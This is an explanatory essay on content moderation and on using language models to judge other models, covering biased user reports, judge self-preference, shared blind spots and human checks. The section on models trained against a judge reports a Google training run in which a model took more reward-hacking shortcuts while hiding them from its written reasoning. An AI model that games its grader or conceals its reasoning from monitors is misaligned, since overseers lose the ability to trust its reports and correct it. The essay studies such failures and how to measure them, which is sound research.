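User reports can be biased even when nobody organises them. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) describes five experiments in which Americans read mock comments and flagged those they would normally report. In the first, 316 Democrats and Republicans saw 24 abusive comments and 24 mildly critical ones, aimed at either their own party or the other. The other experiments covered vaccination, climate change and abortion. Participants flagged about half of the abuse overall, but were 17% to 63% more likely to flag it when it targeted their own side.

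Suppose 900 supporters of party A and 100 supporters of party B read two equally abusive comments, one about each party. If 6% of readers report abuse of their own side and 4% report abuse of the other, the comment about party A gets 58 reports and the comment about party B gets 42. A platform that automatically hid any comment with at least 50 reports would hide only the first, although every report was honest and both comments broke the rule.

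Platforms can avoid this by using reports to decide which posts to examine, then judging each post on its content. Some of the users surveyed for *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) wanted platforms to verify that each report came from a person and had no political agenda behind it, though their answers don't show whether verification works. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently submit plainly unfounded ones, but this does little about a crowd whose members each report once.

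### Models trained against a judge

Reinforcement learning can produce the same kind of adaptation in a model when a judge scores its attempts. If the judge penalises only the violations it detects, training favours both attempts without violations and attempts with violations the judge misses. Text addressed to an LLM judge can also sway its verdict.

In October 2026 Google described a training error that had this effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) announced the error, and the details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is quoted at some length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn a high score without properly doing the task) to the reasoning that the model wrote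 before answering.

Over the course of training, signs of such shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to them became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone monitoring only those terms would have thought the problem was disappearing. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

For illustration, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% rise in signs reflects an equal rise in shortcuts.

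| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

Someone who counted the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would see a 10% fall, while the number of hidden shortcuts had quadrupled. The number of violations detected, $D$, depends on both the true number, $V$, and the share that the enforcer catches, $R$:

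$$D = V \times R$$

The same arithmetic applies to a platform. If it removes 10% fewer violations while its recall drops from 80% to 60%, violations have risen by 20%. A falling count reflects fewer violations only if $R$ has fallen proportionally less than $D$, and the enforcer can't establish that from its own detections.

Google also did a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But this compares only two runs, and the size of the effect could be quite different in another model.

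OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that training against a judge of the reasoning can make models more capable and better behaved when the training pressure is light. Reasoning that is hidden from the judge can still be dishonest. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a different penalty, for straying far from the model's original behaviour, also led models to take shortcuts while their reasoning described an honest attempt. OpenAI has also observed models reasoning more about how they are being graded or overseen, and warns that such reasoning may not stay visible in what they write.

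### Ways to respond

Faster policy updates reduce how long a disguise works. A disguise costs the inhaler seller £2 and is worth £10 if it succeeds, so it is profitable only while it succeeds more than 20% of the time. The website can therefore make disguises unprofitable without catching all of them. Policy-as-prompt helps because staff can add a new term the same day, and judges given explanations of new terms do somewhat better. But *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a cycle in which banning terms leads users to invent others and to communicate through images and sound. A platform that updates only its list of words will keep falling behind these users, and each added word may also catch people who use it to discuss recovery.

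Users' behaviour is often harder to disguise than their words. An enforcer can consider a whole conversation, as the Roblox findings suggest it should, or look for links between accounts. OpenAI's case against the Iranian influence operation relied partly on where the accounts seemed to come from, because many individual requests looked ordinary. But behavioural signals can mislead. No Kings was suspended because Meta's software wrongly classified an unusual pattern of activity as a hostile bot. These signals are therefore better grounds for further review than for automatic punishment.

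Keeping judges out of training is impractical when a model has to learn from graded answers, but developers can stop the judge from grading the reasoning. Google's comparison run is the most direct evidence here for doing so. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a method whose reinforcement learning stage rewards only what the model does, to avoid teaching it to trick the grader. The speaker acknowledges that an earlier stage of the training puts some pressure on the reasoning. Developers can also reserve a second judge for testing the finished model, though it will miss the same violations if it shares the first judge's faults.

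One advantage of random human checks is that rewording a post can't lower its chance of being selected. Suppose the website checks one post in 50, and a seller caught by a reviewer loses an account worth £200. The expected loss is £4 a post, which cancels the £4 gain from the disguise. With a million posts a day, the website would need 20,000 checks, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts if each check took a minute. TikTok would need around eight million checks a day at the same rate, so a large platform would have to concentrate checks on the most serious risks. Heavy penalties also make reviewers' mistakes more harmful, and reviewers need to know the community well enough to recognise its coded language.

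There is little direct evidence on how well random checks deter people. The closest comparison in these studies is Tellmi, a small mental health app that Haime and Biddle tested alongside the three larger platforms. People moderate all of its posts, and even searches for coded terms returned only harmless discussions. But Tellmi attracts a different kind of user, and its moderation depends on limits that a large platform would struggle to impose. Nobody can post between 11 p.m. and 8:30 a.m., when its moderators are offline, and the app restricts posting when they have too much to review.

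## When a model checks its own work

Tellmi is small enough to have people read every post. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot breaks the rules may have millions of answers a day to check, so it often uses a language model to check them. That model may come from the same company or be the chatbot itself with a different prompt. The check is then partly circular, because whatever led the chatbot to break a rule may also lead the checker to overlook the violation.

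| Arrangement | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A model judges its own output | A chatbot rereads its answer before the user sees it | It misreads the rule the same way both times |
| A relative judges the output | A company's moderation model screens its chatbot | The two models share training data and methods |
| One judge both trains and tests a model | The judge that scored answers in training also counts violations before release | Training removes only what the judge detects, and the test can't find the rest |
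| A model writes the policy or the labels | A large model drafts rules for a small one to enforce | The system matches the draft, which may not be what the company wanted |

OpenAI reports using some of these arrangements. It trains its main reasoning models to learn its safety policies and reason about them before answering, a method it calls deliberative alignment. Another OpenAI model, Safety Reasoner, then checks the output of systems such as GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. For images and Sora 2 videos, it checks in steps and can block an unsafe result in real time. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that part of GPT-4's training signal came from a rule-based reward model that penalised policy violations.

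OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner to match the judgements of human experts, which gives its checks some basis outside the models. But if the experts never labelled a certain kind of violation, the chatbot and Safety Reasoner both have to rely on the rest of their training, which may be much the same.

### The cost of a shared fault

Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in 2% of its answers, or 20,000 out of a million. If a judge makes mistakes unrelated to the chatbot's and misses 10% of these violations, it lets through 2,000 (0.2% of all answers) and reports a violation rate of 1.8%, close to the true rate.

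Now suppose half of the violations come from a misreading of the rule that the judge shares. It misses all 10,000 of those and 10% of the others, so 11,000 violations (1.1% of answers) get through and the measured rate is 0.9%. If $v$ is the true violation rate, $b$ the share of violations the judge can't recognise, and $m$ the share of the others that it misses, then

$$\text{let through} = v\,[\,b + (1-b)m\,], \qquad \text{measured rate} = v(1-b)(1-m)$$

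The formula leaves out false positives, which would raise the measured rate. The company could not tell from the judge's output that anything was wrong, because 0.9% looks like the result of a better chatbot.

A second judge helps only if its faults differ from the first judge's. The table shows how many of the 20,000 violations would get past both.

| Second judge | Violations let through |
|---|---|
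| None | 11,000 |
| A relative with the same blind spot, which misses 10% of the rest | 10,100 |
| An outside judge with half of the same blind spot, which misses 30% of the rest | 6,800 |
| An outside judge with no shared blind spot, which misses 30% of everything | 3,300 |

The outside judges are worse at catching ordinary violations than the relative, but they are much more useful here.

Training against the faulty judge makes the measurement worse. If training eliminates 90% of the violations of the kind the judge can recognise, and none of the others, 11,000 remain. The true rate has fallen by 45%, from 2% to 1.1%, but the rate the judge reports has fallen by 90%, from 0.9% to 0.09%. This would happen even if the model never learned to disguise violations.

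A judge model can share a fault with related models without favouring their answers. It would pass the same violation in an answer from a competitor's chatbot. Self-preference is a separate problem, in which the judge treats the competitor's answer more harshly. Researchers have studied self-preference more closely, partly because they can test for it by changing whose answer the judge sees.

### Whether judges favour their own answers

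In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models could recognise their own news summaries and tended to prefer them, and that the two were correlated. The finding suggested that a company couldn't trust a model to grade itself, although a model may also prefer its own summary because that summary is better. Later studies therefore looked only at cases where the model's own answer was worse than the alternative.

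Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this isn't enough. If a question was too hard for a model to answer, it may also be too hard for the model to judge, and the model may pick its own wrong answer more or less by chance. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model and measured the difference:

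$$\text{self-preference} = p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{other}}$$

Here $p_{\text{own}}$ is the probability that the judge picks its own wrong answer over a better one, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the probability that it picks the other model's wrong answer over the same better one. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being better and other models' wrong answers about 43%, so only the difference of 19 percentage points counts as self-preference.

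Across 16 models and nine datasets, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. On the news summaries from the 2024 work, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to pick their own inferior summary than another model's. That reversal has a weakness, because the researchers used GPT-5, a model related to both judges, to decide which summaries were inferior. They had first tuned its instructions against a small set of human judgements.

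Some self-preference remained after the control, especially in larger models. Llama 3.3 70B still had an excess of 23 points on the multiple-choice questions, though there were only 58 of them. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting reduced the bias in some models but seemed to increase it in the Qwen models.

The result shows that most judges do not favour their own answers, but this does not make them safe to use on their own work, because they can still pick a wrong answer when a question is too hard. The cause of the error affects the remedy. An equally capable judge from another company would avoid self-preference, but the same questions might be too hard for it. In that case, a more capable judge or a person who knows the subject is needed.

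In April 2026, Yang, Hu and colleagues published measurements of newer models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They gave 20 models 100 general tasks, such as explaining how to clean a showerhead, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer out of ten. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, once in each order. The researchers measured how often each model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose an arbitrarily designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

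| Judge | Chose its own answer both times | Baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. A neutral score doesn't always mean that a model judged fairly. Llama 3.2 3B scored about zero because it rarely chose the same answer when the order of the answers was reversed.

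The baseline corrects for how consistently a judge chooses, but it probably doesn't correct for the judge's taste in style, which Yang and colleagues intended it to do. Since the designated answer is arbitrary, a judge that prefers bulleted lists will choose it at most about half the time. If the judge also writes in bulleted lists, it will choose its own answers more often than that and appear to prefer itself. The quality scores are uncertain too, because they come from two models. On difficult cases, three human experts agreed with the scores 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equally good.

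The researchers had judges compare the answers separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority, which reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. Meta's moderation prompt already splits a policy into steps similarly, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether this reduces self-preference in moderation. The tasks in both studies have little to do with rule-breaking, and a moderation judge usually checks one answer against a rule instead of choosing between two.

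### Self-preference in safety grading

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau et al., 2026) comes closer to content enforcement. It tested seven models on 500 prompts about risks to children, including requests for help with gaining a child's trust and messages from teenagers who had become dependent on a chatbot. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer from 1 (safe) to 5, with their scores weighted 70%, 25% and 5%. The two Claude models tested had the lowest failure rates, 2.3% and 7.0%, while GPT-5.4 failed on 58.0% of the prompts. The 70% weight given to a Claude model's scores raises an obvious suspicion of favouritism.

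The ranking held up under several checks. When the researchers removed Opus 4.6 from the panel, its answers still had a low failure rate, and GPT-5.4's answers still had a high one. The ranking was also much the same when a single judge graded every answer, except when that judge was Gemini, which agreed least with people. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to have rated its own answers poorly too. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found no strong pattern of judges favouring models from their own families in these comparisons.

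A more sensitive analysis did find some leniency. It used 7,489 individual verdicts and adjusted for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed. The odds that a judge would flag an answer were about 30% lower when the answer came from its own family. If an unrelated judge would flag 20% of a model's answers, a judge from the model's own family would flag about 15%. This effect is small compared with the differences between models, since the odds of a flag were about six times as high for GPT-5.4's answers as for Opus 4.6's. The same-family pairs appear to be models judging their own answers, so the result doesn't show whether a judge is lenient towards a different model from the same company.

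*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that judges favoured models from their own family in simulated counselling sessions, but its test was weak. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeat GPT-4o-mini's judgements on whether eight chatbots' answers were harmful. The two judges agreed on 60.3% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 61.9% of those from Gemini 2.5. The researchers reasoned that self-preference would have raised agreement on OpenAI's model. But if GPT-4o-mini were lenient towards GPT-3.5 and Gemini weren't, the two judges would agree less often. For five of the other chatbots, the judges agreed only about half the time, as two coin tosses would, so a modest bias could easily have gone unnoticed.

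The main MHSafeEval experiment also used one judge both to guide a search and to score its results. GPT-4o-mini played the client, revised the conversation to provoke harmful advice, and decided whether the advice was harmful. The search stopped as soon as the judge found harm, or after five revisions. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless conversations and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm across six harmless attempts (the original and five revisions) is $1 - 0.9^6$, or 47%.

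The measured failure rate for GPT-3.5 rose from 60.3% without revisions to 94.3% with them. Much of the rise may be real, since the revisions were meant to make the conversations more dangerous, but some of it could be false alarms. Two experts reviewed 100 sample dialogues, and both found harm in about 79% of the judge-flagged dialogues they rated.

### Comparing a company's rules, models and judges

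Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *SpecEval* that a company's model should, at the very least, follow the company's written rules when the company's own model is the judge. For each rule, they used 20 prompts intended to test it, such as a message from a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. The judge then decided whether each answer complied.

| Company | Rules | Prompts | Answers its own model judged compliant |
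|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google | 23 | 460 | 64% |

These figures don't estimate how often the models break rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that would draw out both violations and compliant answers. Google's low score is also weaker evidence against its models, because its rules came from Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, and there was less reason to expect the later Gemini models to follow them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated the prompts for all three companies, so the whole comparison depends on the test prompts that one model produced.

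A low score shows that the model, the judge or the rule has a problem. A high score is less informative, because it would also result if the model and the judge shared a misunderstanding. Ahmed and colleagues therefore repeated the grading with judges from all three companies and averaged their verdicts. The scores changed little, which is some evidence that the judges weren't especially lenient towards models from their own company.

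But judges from different companies can make the same mistake. Under one OpenAI rule, the model should try to prevent imminent harm, but give only generic advice and say that it lacks expertise. In one emergency, several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked their answers as violations. The judges followed the rule's wording at the expense of its purpose. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording as well as the judges. A company that trained its model on these verdicts might teach it to withhold useful help.

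More recent work checks the rules themselves. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched for contradictions in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. They divided it into 405 rules and grouped those on related subjects. A language model then looked for pairs of rules that no answer could satisfy together, and had to describe a specific situation in which they would conflict.

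The model reported 13 contradictions, but people confirmed only five and most of the rest were false alarms, so the human check was essential. In one case, a user asks a chatbot to add comments to code that contains a syntax error. Under one rule, the chatbot should leave everything else unchanged, but under another, code should normally run. A judge could mark a violation whether the chatbot fixes the error or leaves it, even though the rules are at fault. OpenAI responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions.

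### Policies and labels written by models

Models can also help write the rules. Wu and colleagues recount a method OpenAI described in 2023, in which GPT-4 labelled content under a draft policy, explained where its labels differed from people's, and suggested clearer wording. People's labels remained the standard, so a disagreement could reveal a vague sentence in the draft.

Wu and colleagues gave the model much more of the work. Their system starts with a one-sentence definition, such as "content that promotes or glorifies violence". Llama 3.3 70B searches the web, extracts rules from what it finds, removes duplicates and arranges the rest into a policy, which a smaller model then enforces. On OpenAI's human-labelled moderation set, the average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.752 with the definition alone to 0.792 with the drafted policies. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 0.810 to 0.831.

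The researchers also compared drafted policies with expert-written ones from Taboola, an advertising company. GPT-4o enforced each version on human-made advertisements and images, with these F1 scores:

| Subject | One-sentence definition | Model-drafted policy | Expert-written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 0.701 | 0.727 | 0.740 |
| Exploitative images | 0.839 | 0.908 | 0.920 |
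| Offensive content | 0.679 | 0.786 | 0.893 |
| Financial claims | 0.553 | 0.597 | 0.833 |

The drafted policy nearly matched the experts on the first two subjects but was far behind on financial claims, where decisions depend on the company's own compliance language and a search engine can't find preferences the company has never published. One of the experts' rules on offensive content bans sensationalised stories about the Amish, a rule that a model would be unlikely to propose unprompted.

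Some of the drafted rules were odd. After reading an article about the language of sex offenders, the model wrote that sexual messages often contain fewer words such as "I" and more such as "you". In another rule, it linked violent content to idioms such as "kill two birds with one stone". A person reading the draft could delete these rules at once, but if nobody reads it, the enforcing model may treat them as company policy.

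Wu and colleagues could measure the value of the drafts because people had labelled the test cases independently. Without such labels, a test can become circular. Suppose the invented website asks a model for a policy on medicines, and the draft also bans medical devices. Another model labels 1,000 test posts according to the draft, and the enforcer matches 98% of the labels. This shows that the enforcer follows the draft well, but the website's owner may never have wanted to ban medical devices such as inhaler spacers. Anthropic's weapons classifiers, which learn from examples that Claude wrote, carry a similar risk.

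### Reasons to trust a model's check of itself

Judging is sometimes easier than answering, which is a point in favor of self-checking. In Roytburg and colleagues' data, when Qwen2.5-32B compared its own failed computer programs with better ones, it gave its own only a 15% chance of being better. On multiple-choice questions it had answered wrongly, it gave its own answers a 68% chance. A judge can probably find the bug in a program by reading it, but judging a factual answer requires the same fact that the model lacked when it answered.

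In moderation, checking a reply is sometimes easier than writing a good one. A judge model can easily see whether an answer contains a home address, even if the chatbot carelessly included it. But recognising that a friendly reply deepens a teenager's dependence on a chatbot takes the same understanding as writing a better reply.

A new prompt can also help a model catch its own mistakes. In SpecEval, OpenAI's model rejected about 24% of its own answers, which it could do because the judge's prompt included the relevant rule and examples. Some of those rejections were mistaken, as with CPR, but they show that the model doesn't approve everything it writes. A new prompt is less useful when the model lacks the necessary information. If it has learned incorrectly that asthma inhalers don't need a prescription in Britain, asking it to check its answer won't correct the error unless the prompt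 supplies the fact.

Judges from other companies avoid some shared faults, but they may have learned from much of the same text, so their agreement can be misleading. Similarly, Xie and colleagues point out that if every model resolves a contradiction in the rules the same way, comparing the models won't reveal it. None of these studies measures how often judges from different companies miss the same violations. In the example above, adding an outside judge could leave between 3,300 and nearly 11,000 violations undetected.

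### What mixed panels and human labels add

CAREBench gives the clearest figures on combining judges with human labels. Parents and clinicians labelled 1,021 answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and the researchers measured how well different versions of the three-company panel agreed with their labels.

| Method | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Panel without examples, majority vote | 0.36 |
| Panel without examples, tuned weights and threshold | 0.50 |
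| Panel with human-labelled examples, equal weights | 0.50 |
| Panel with human-labelled examples, tuned weights and threshold | 0.55 |
| One parent compared with another | 0.52 |

Using judges from three companies wasn't enough to get good agreement with people. Much of the improvement came from human labels, which served as examples in the prompt and guided the choice of weights. The final panel agreed with people about as well as two parents agreed with each other, but its agreement score of 0.55 may be slightly inflated because the researchers seem to have tuned the panel on the same labels used to test it.

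The tuned panel also relies heavily on Opus 4.6. The benchmark flags an answer if the weighted score is at least 1.7, so a 2 from Opus is enough even if the other judges give a 1. A 5 from Gemini is not enough if the other two give a 1. If Opus gives a 1, GPT-5.4 has to give at least a 4, or at least a 3 if Gemini gives a 5. This weighting may be the best way to match the parents' labels, but it gives little protection against a fault in Opus. A company that mainly wants to find shared blind spots could instead send every disagreement between judges to a person.

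People also need to check some answers on which all the judges agree. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns that evaluating models with other models can add uncertainty unless human or task-based checks anchor the results. If a chatbot breaks a rule in 2% of its answers, a fairly small random sample would be enough to detect a serious shared fault. If the judge's mistakes were independent of the chatbot's, people would expect to find about four violations in 2,000 answers the judge had passed. If the judge couldn't recognise half of the violations, they would expect about 22.

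Yang and colleagues estimate that labelling 2,000 answers would cost $5,000 to $7,500 if three people each spent two to three minutes on every answer at $25 an hour. Their two model judges scored as many answers for $77.81. Clinicians would cost more than ordinary annotators, and rarer violations would require much larger samples. But a company could use models for routine grading and still afford a human check of this size, by reviewers who don't see the models' verdicts, before each major release.
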